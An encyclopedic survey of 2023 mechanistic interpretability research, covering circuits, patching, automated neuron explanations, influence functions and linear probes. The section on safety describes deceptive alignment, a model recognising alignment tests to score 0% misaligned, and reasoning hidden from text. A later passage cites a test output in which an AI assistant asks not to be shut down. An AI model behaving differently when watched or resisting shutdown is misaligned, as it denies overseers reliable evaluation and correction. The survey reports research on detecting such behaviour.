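# Mechanistic interpretability in 2023: automated circuits, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

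## The start of 2023: what the field knew, who joined it and what it was for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs by examining the numbers inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets its constants, called weights, by gradually adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The engineers who build a language model can look up every number in it and still not know why it gives one answer rather than another. Researchers study the finished network much as a programmer would study a compiled program whose source code is missing.

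Mechanistic interpretability took shape around 2020, when Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced small groups of connected neurons in an image classifier, and it moved to language models over the next two years. At the start of 2023, researchers had a shared vocabulary, a few worked examples in small models, and a theory of why most neurons were hard to interpret. During the year they automated parts of the work they had done by hand, steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, and began to study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

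### From tokens to logits

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every later layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory because layers add to it rather than overwrite it.

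Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies a transformed version of the information there. The MLP layer works on each position separately, through a row of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple function, in the simplest case a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any other number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes while it processes an input.

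After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another table of weights to get a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits are turned into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to come next. To write text, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

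Since the components only add to the stream, a logit is (apart from a rescaling step) a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers, which researchers can examine one by one. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. In the best-known small circuit, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token that came before it. A later head, the induction head, uses those marks to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the text has reached "Aunt" again, the induction head raises the logit of "Sally".

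An attention head that seems to fit a hypothesis may still have no effect on the model's behaviour, so researchers test their hypotheses by intervening. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero, to see whether the behaviour breaks. But the activation may never be zero in normal use, in which case the damage is hard to interpret. Activation patching avoids this problem by using a value from another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If "Paris" is now more likely than "Rome", that activation carried the information about the landmark.

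### Superposition

In 2023, most neurons could not be interpreted as single features, although they were the natural place to look for them. Many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated kinds of input. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

An example with two neurons and three features shows how this could work. The two activations are coordinates in a plane, and the features are directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is how far the current point lies along that feature's direction. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which makes all three readings correct. If A and B are both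 active at strength 1, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

How well this scheme works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a clash happens on about 0.03% of inputs, or one in a hundred of the inputs where any feature is active. A network that gave each neuron its own feature would have no clashes, but it would lose the third feature entirely. The overlapping scheme is better for rare features, but it makes the neurons harder to interpret. The first neuron in the example looks polysemantic because its activation changes when any of the three features is present.

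This picture shaped most of what researchers built in 2023, but in 2026 some of its originators argued against it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the early evidence from image models. He and Olah had once found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and took this for superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He concedes that these percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire,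 likewise reports that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. The arithmetic of the three-feature example holds either way, but researchers now dispute how much real networks use it.

### A network decoded in full: addition on a clock

In January 2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* gave the clearest sign that a person could decode a trained network from end to end. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data,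 its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

The network had arrived at trigonometry. Its embedding table places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, by storing cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and the attention and MLP layers do this with two identities from school mathematics:

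cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The output weights combine these into a score for every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens here only when *c* is the right answer. But a single frequency would leave only a small gap between the right answer and the runner-up. With *k* = 1, for example, the number next to the right answer still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their cosines all peak at the right answer but differ from one another everywhere else. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

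Several independent checks support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that sines and cosines at the five frequencies reproduce the table of weights from neurons to logits with an error under 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowered the error on test pairs. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while ablating all the others slightly improved its performance.

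Understanding the circuit also explained the jump in test accuracy. By removing chosen frequencies at each stage of training, researchers could measure the memorising and generalising parts of the network separately. The trigonometric circuit grew steadily, long before test accuracy rose. The jump came later, when weight decay, which shrinks unneeded weights during training, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which drowned out the general one until it was removed.

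Decoding one network does not show how others solve the same problem. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that networks can learn a different algorithm for modular addition, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites this result as evidence that training settings can change the mechanism. Modular addition also suited the method unusually well because it has a clean mathematical structure that the researchers understood beforehand, whereas no one knows of a comparable formula for writing an essay.

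### New people and shared tools

A newcomer in 2023 could start doing this work on a laptop, largely because of free software. TransformerLens, a library originally developed by Neel Nanda, lets a researcher record, change or delete any activation while a model runs, so an activation patching experiment takes only a few lines of code. Sawant and Krejčí point out that standard machine learning software is designed for training and gives little help with taking a trained model apart. In April 2023 the non-profit group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of sixteen models for researchers to study, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 saved snapshots of each model from training.

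Training programmes brought new people into the field. Nanda ran a mechanistic interpretability stream in MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing worked there on *Copy Suppression* (2023), which describes a single attention head in the small language model GPT-2 that lowers a word's logit when the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text. Curt Tigges and Oskar Hollinsworth wrote *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, and MATS scholars also produced one of the year's two main papers on sparse autoencoders. Several stayed in the field. McDougall had joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind by 2025, and Tigges is the first author of Goodfire's 2026 paper on neurons.

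Some of the most telling figures on the influx come from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses in France and thought the influx was a mistake. He reported in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that 14 of the 16 final projects that June at ARENA, a course in engineering skills for safety research, had been on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. An ARENA organiser, who had since joined Nanda's stream, objected in the comments that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants chose interpretability partly because they had spent time around people who worked on it. This is a fair point about the projects' purpose, but it hardly weakens the evidence that beginners were moving into interpretability.

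Apollo Research started in London in 2023 with two lines of work, interpretability and tests for deceptive behaviour, and later became known mostly for the tests. Timaeus followed in October with a programme called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a network during training, in the hope of catching important changes as they happen. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had active interpretability teams by August.

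### Would any of it make AI safer?

Many of the newcomers were motivated partly by concern about AI safety. An AI system with aims of its own might behave well while people were testing it, and so look just like a trustworthy one from the outside. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. They hoped to tell the two systems apart by reading the computation behind their behaviour. Nanda had published a list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI, including auditing for deception, which he thought would be much easier than understanding a whole model.

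On 9 February, Stephen Casper of MIT began a twelve-part critique with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). He objected to the field's standards of evidence. Researchers, he argued, showed the examples that had worked, on tasks that a short program could solve, and each explanation took so much expert labour that the method would not scale. He wanted them to prove their understanding on practical tasks, such as predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs, editing it to behave as specified, or replacing it with something simpler. The modular addition work did replace a network with a formula, but modular addition never needed a network. Casper also doubted that dealing with deception required mechanistic methods in particular, because a deceptive model resembles one with a planted trojan, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off, and engineers had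 other ways of dealing with trojans.

Segerie's post in August questioned the purpose of interpretability. He wrote that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. Researchers had explained grokking only after observing it, so he doubted that they would ever predict a dangerous ability in advance. He also objected to the idea of listing all of a model's features and looking for the bad ones, because a feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. On deception, he borrowed an argument from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, that a model that would seize power if it got the chance need not be planning to do so when someone inspects it, so the inspection may find no such plan. Segerie preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English and to read what they wrote.

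The safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge basic science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, though he agreed that too many beginners had chosen the field. Rohin Shah of DeepMind described interpretability as a bet that it would give new capabilities to alignment techniques not yet invented. He was already losing interest in decoding small algorithmic tasks by hand, and wanted more work on practical problems because they make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Hubinger accepted that finding deception with interpretability tools was very hard, but thought the alternatives were even harder because a model's deception need not appear in any text that people can read.

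In the discussion under Charbel-Raphaël's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that a useful explanation of a randomly chosen part of a model should capture about 90% of what training had put into it. Work on curve detectors in image models, one of the field's leading examples, had explained roughly half of the loss. Because the last improvements in loss take most of the training, he guessed that this work captured well under 10% of what training had put in. His estimate is rough, but it addresses how much of a model an explanation covers, which a collection of successful examples cannot show.

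In a later review of his post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and that "out of reach" was a little too strong for the auditing of deception. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat simpler methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. In 2025, a reader offered a partial counterexample in the post's comments. OpenAI researchers had found raised activity in a "toxic persona" feature in a model that their main behavioural test scored as 0% misaligned. The feature gave a real signal that the test did not detect, but a toxic persona is quite different from a concealed plan.

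### The purpose, restated

By then the two camps had moved closer together. Casper and Nanda both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In an interview that July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin introduced Nanda as someone who had given up hope of full reverse-engineering. Nanda had also come to think that no existing method would reliably certify a superintelligent system as safe. He thought interpretability might turn up evidence of deception, but that failing to find any would prove little, and that interpretability should be one of several imperfect defences.

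His team made this its policy on 1 December 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. Networks often compensate when researchers ablate a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret, and sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. The team now judges its work by measurable tasks and tries the simplest method first, which is close to what Casper had asked for in 2023.

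Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is the closest anyone has come to the old hope of detecting misalignment behind a model's good behaviour. The method needed very little understanding of the model, which Google DeepMind considers an advantage.

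*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the change, arguing that if interpretability must beat simpler methods on every task, the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues take the opposite side, arguing that the field should judge its insights by the concrete decisions they make possible.

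Anthropic's team had held on longest to the aim of understanding networks completely. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the team too had shifted, towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons bears on the 2023 argument between Segerie, who proposed reading what models write, and Hubinger, who answered that a model need not write down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and his team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that never appears in the text.

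## Spring to autumn 2023: automating the explanation of neurons, circuits and training data

Casper had complained in February 2023 that each explanation of a network required too much expert labour. Over the following months, several groups wrote software to automate parts of the work. Their programs searched for circuits, described neurons in English and traced a model's outputs back to its training texts. The programs analysed far more than people could have by hand, but it was hard to tell whether the results were right.

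### Greater-than, by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) illustrate the labour involved in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. They added up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracted those of the invalid ones, for an average score of 0.817 on a scale from −1 to 1.

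To find the components responsible, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that the same calculation would accept nearly every ending. When a component that normally makes years above 32 more likely receives the 01 sentence, it also makes the years from 02 to 32 more likely, and the score drops. They used path patching, a finer form of activation patching that changes what one component passes along a chosen route and leaves its other effects alone.

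They began at the logits and patched the direct contributions of all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time. The last four MLP layers and one attention head mattered most. MLP layers cannot read from earlier tokens, so another component had to supply the start year. Further patching found seven attention heads that attend to the start year and write it into the residual stream at the last position. The MLP layers then raise the logits of later years. When everything outside this circuit received the 01 sentences, the model kept 89.5% of its original score. When the circuit received them instead and everything else received the original sentences, the score fell to −0.366, meaning the model gave the wrong years more probability than the right ones.

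### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that researchers looking for circuits followed a routine. They chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, drew the network as a graph of components and connections, and used patching to find and remove the parts that made no difference. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

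ACDC needs a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts (here, the 01 sentences) and a threshold. It starts with the whole graph and works from output to input. At each component, it tests the incoming connections one at a time, replacing the connection's value with the one from the corrupted prompt and running the model. It then measures the KL divergence, which is how far the predicted probabilities are from those of the intact model. If the divergence has risen by less than the threshold, ACDC deletes the connection, which carries the corrupted value from then on. Otherwise the connection stays.

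Suppose the threshold is 0.01, earlier deletions have brought the divergence to 0.040, and ACDC has reached the MLP in layer 10 (the numbers are invented). Corrupting the connection from a head in layer 9 raises the divergence to 0.095. This rise of 0.055 is above the threshold, so ACDC keeps the connection. Corrupting the connection from a head in layer 3 raises the divergence only to 0.043, so ACDC deletes it, and the next test starts from 0.043. Small increases can therefore add up, and the result can depend on the order of the tests.

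On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Hanna and colleagues had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five component types in the circuit.

ACDC was less dependable elsewhere, and its results varied a good deal with the metric and the corrupted prompts. The clearest case involved Tracr, which compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit exactly. On two Tracr models, ACDC did badly when it patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. Researchers studying a network whose circuit is still unknown cannot compare ACDC's output with the correct circuit to decide which setting to use.

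ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the right answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues had analysed by hand in 2022, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Some heads copy "Mary" to the output, while others lower its logit. ACDC found these negative heads only at very small thresholds. Explaining them took more manual work, in which *Copy Suppression* showed that such heads lower the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat. In December, Gould, Ong and colleagues described successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

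Conmy and colleagues warned that circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard for comparison, because researchers may have included connections that do nothing and missed some that matter. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a later set of teaching notes, rates the algorithm as relatively poor and values it mainly for framing circuit discovery as a search that software can carry out and researchers can check against known circuits.

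### A faster approximation

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which soon becomes impractical in a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed to estimate the effects instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. One backward pass, the calculation that researchers normally use for training, yields the gradient for every activation at once. The estimate is then a multiplication:

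estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect of the patch is (5 − 2) × −0.4 = −1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. Nanda estimated that this would be 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the formula is a linear approximation around the current activation, so it works fairly well for small changes, such as patching one head's output, and badly for large ones, such as patching a whole residual stream.

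In October, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every connection in this way and keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was surprising because ACDC measures the effects that EAP only estimates, and the estimates were poor. On one task they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects, and they were typically about twice as large as the true effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that EAP works despite this because the order of the scores matters more than their size for picking out a circuit.

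EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the intact model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient there is also zero. Other metrics can also have flat spots that hide important connections. The usual remedy is EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients). *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as replacing the single gradient with an average over points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind identified two ways attribution patching misses important components and proposed a corrected version called AtP*.

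EAP-IG has been the method to beat since 2025. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared the main methods on four tasks and several models. For each method they built circuits of many sizes and measured how faithful each one was to the full model:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score is the difference between two logits, and a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. Averaged over all sizes, the distance from 1 was about 0.7 for random circuits and between 0.00 and 0.22 for EAP-IG, which did best overall. Exact patching did not always perform best. It tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

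Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) reported that competitors had matched or beaten EAP-IG, mostly by building on it. One team averaged its scores with those of other methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign across samples of the data. ACDC is still useful when finding a small circuit matters more than saving compute. In *MechRL* (2026), it returned the smallest faithful circuit for nine of ten behaviours.

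A faithful circuit can differ from the one a person would find. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), the circuits found by EAP and its variants reproduced the IOI behaviour perfectly on a patching test, but they contained only 60 to 67% of the heads in the circuit found by hand.

### The pitfalls of patching

The result of patching depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and measures the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how much these choices matter. Some researchers added random noise to the vectors of key tokens, while others swapped the tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, patching GPT-2 XL gave a sharp peak around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. That peak was two to five times as high as with swapped tokens. In the IOI task, noise made a helpful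 head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping tokens. They also prefer to measure the difference between two logits rather than the probability of the right answer, because the probability can miss components that make that answer less likely.

In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues used noise-based patching, which they called causal tracing, to locate facts in the earlier and middle MLP layers. They used this finding to build ROME, an editor that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME worked better at the layer to which a fact had been traced, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the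 edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Editing the usual layers worked even though many facts seemed to be stored well outside them. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the information is. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edited layer can probably outweigh a fact stored elsewhere. But the result removed one of the main practical arguments for locating facts.

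Another dispute, over patches that change only one direction within an activation, grew out of causal abstraction. In this framework, researchers write their explanation as a small program and test whether its variables match parts of the network. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that may add numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If the program computes the first sum using the carry from the second, it returns 32 instead of 42. If some direction in the model's activations represents the carry, patching that direction from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer 32 too. In March 2023 Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction for which such swaps work most often.

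In November, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a search like this can succeed for the wrong reason. A tiny network that returns whatever number it receives shows the problem. It has three activations:

- The first equals the input but has no effect on the output.
- The second is always 0, though the network would count it double if it were not.
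- The third equals the input and passes straight to the output.

An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first, the sum of the first two activations rises from 1 to 5. The patch splits the increase evenly between them, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the input. But on real inputs the network never uses the second activation to produce its output. It uses only the third, which the direction leaves out.

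Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024 that good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Geiger is also an author of the version of the Makelov paper that appeared at a conference later that year, so the disagreement was probably not fundamental. DAS is still in use, and it came first in the part of the *MIB* benchmark that tests methods for locating a variable.

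### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

On 9 May, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated a different job, describing what a neuron responds to. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron was highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
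2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

This automated interpretability score became a standard measure in the field. More than 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

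The researchers also listed more basic limits. No short description fits a polysemantic neuron. The method also ignores what a neuron does to the output. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or help to count sentences. And a description that fits ordinary text may fail on unusual text. The researchers had some success when they looked for directions across many neurons instead. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that these directions scored an average of 0.718 in one layer, against 0.147 for single neurons.

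In September, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Precision, the share of phrases fitting the explanation that activated the neuron, was 0.64. Recall, the share of phrases activating the neuron that fitted the explanation, was 0.50. These results are poor for the best explanations in the set.

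Their example is a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten passages, the five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. The first five contain "2000", so the prediction is right. The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score although half of it is false.

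Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than random groups. Groups chosen by their measured activations had much more effect, so the explanations were at least partly at fault. But they found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and they doubted that neurons were the right unit to explain.

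Later systems dealt with some of these problems. In MAIA (2024), which studies image models, a language model proposes a description, generates images to test it and revises it based on the results. In the same year the research group Transluce trained a small model specifically to describe neurons and published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers have also moved beyond describing one unit at a time. In December 2025 Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. These answers also need checking, since a fluent answer can be wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that the neuron is a reasonable unit after all, because a circuit described in single neurons involves only a small share of them.

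### Tracing outputs back to training data

Another way to explain a model's output is to identify the training texts responsible for it. In principle, one could remove a text, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for billions of texts is impractical. Influence functions, an old technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. In August 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the technique to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

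They asked how an output would change if one training text counted slightly more. The formula is:

influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's loss (its prediction error) on that text, and ∇*f* is the gradient of the output under study, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves near the trained model's parameters.

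With a single parameter, the Hessian, the training-loss gradient and the output gradient are ordinary numbers. Suppose they are 4, −2 and 3. The loss on this text falls as the parameter rises, so giving the text more weight increases the parameter. The curvature of the total loss limits the increase to 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of added weight. The output rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, so it rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per unit of added weight. The formula gives the same result: −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5.

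For a model with billions of parameters, the Hessian has billions of rows and columns, and no computer can store or invert it. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million entries each.

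The team studied models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and found that larger models' outputs had a more abstract connection to the training texts that influenced them most. One test output was a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little else to do with it. For the largest, they were about related themes such as survival and machines with human feelings.

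Even the largest model was sensitive to word order. Texts that mentioned "the first President of the United States" before "George Washington" influenced how it completed a sentence with the same order, but texts with the two phrases reversed had almost no influence.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have fully converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters does not reliably indicate a change in its behaviour. Their tests used fine-tuned models, so they do not directly contradict Anthropic's results on pretraining, but they give reason to doubt the method in general, and individual rankings of influential texts need independent support.

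The finding about word order got such support in September 2023, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues published *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", and the models could not then answer questions that gave B and asked for A.

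## May to December 2023: reading and steering models through directions in their activations

While some researchers automated the search for circuits, others looked for a single direction in a model's activations that corresponded to a property such as honesty. They used this direction to detect the property in the model or to change the model's behaviour. This only works if models represent properties as directions, and some of the most carefully controlled evidence on that question came from research using a board game.

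### Othello and the linear representation debate

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The next move the model rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another copy, trained only on games that did not begin with one particular move of the four legal openings, made illegal moves 0.02% of the time, so it cannot simply have memorised games.

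To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The team then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe read a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. The model evidently used a representation of the board, but apparently not a linear one.

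In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for black and white. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has the value +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to flip the sign on White's turns, which a linear probe cannot do. The black-and-white probe had probably learned little about colour, since about 53% of the squares were empty and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the other colours would score roughly 76%.

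This mattered for steering because it made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition:

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

Here *x* is the residual stream, *v* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *α* sets the strength. After they flipped a disc this way at every layer, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 when the activations were left alone.

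A linear direction also helps researchers trace circuits, because they can split it into contributions from each component, as they can with a logit. The team found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have already used, and a probe right after those heads could tell whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy. Their account of the model was incomplete, because late in the game the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model therefore probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

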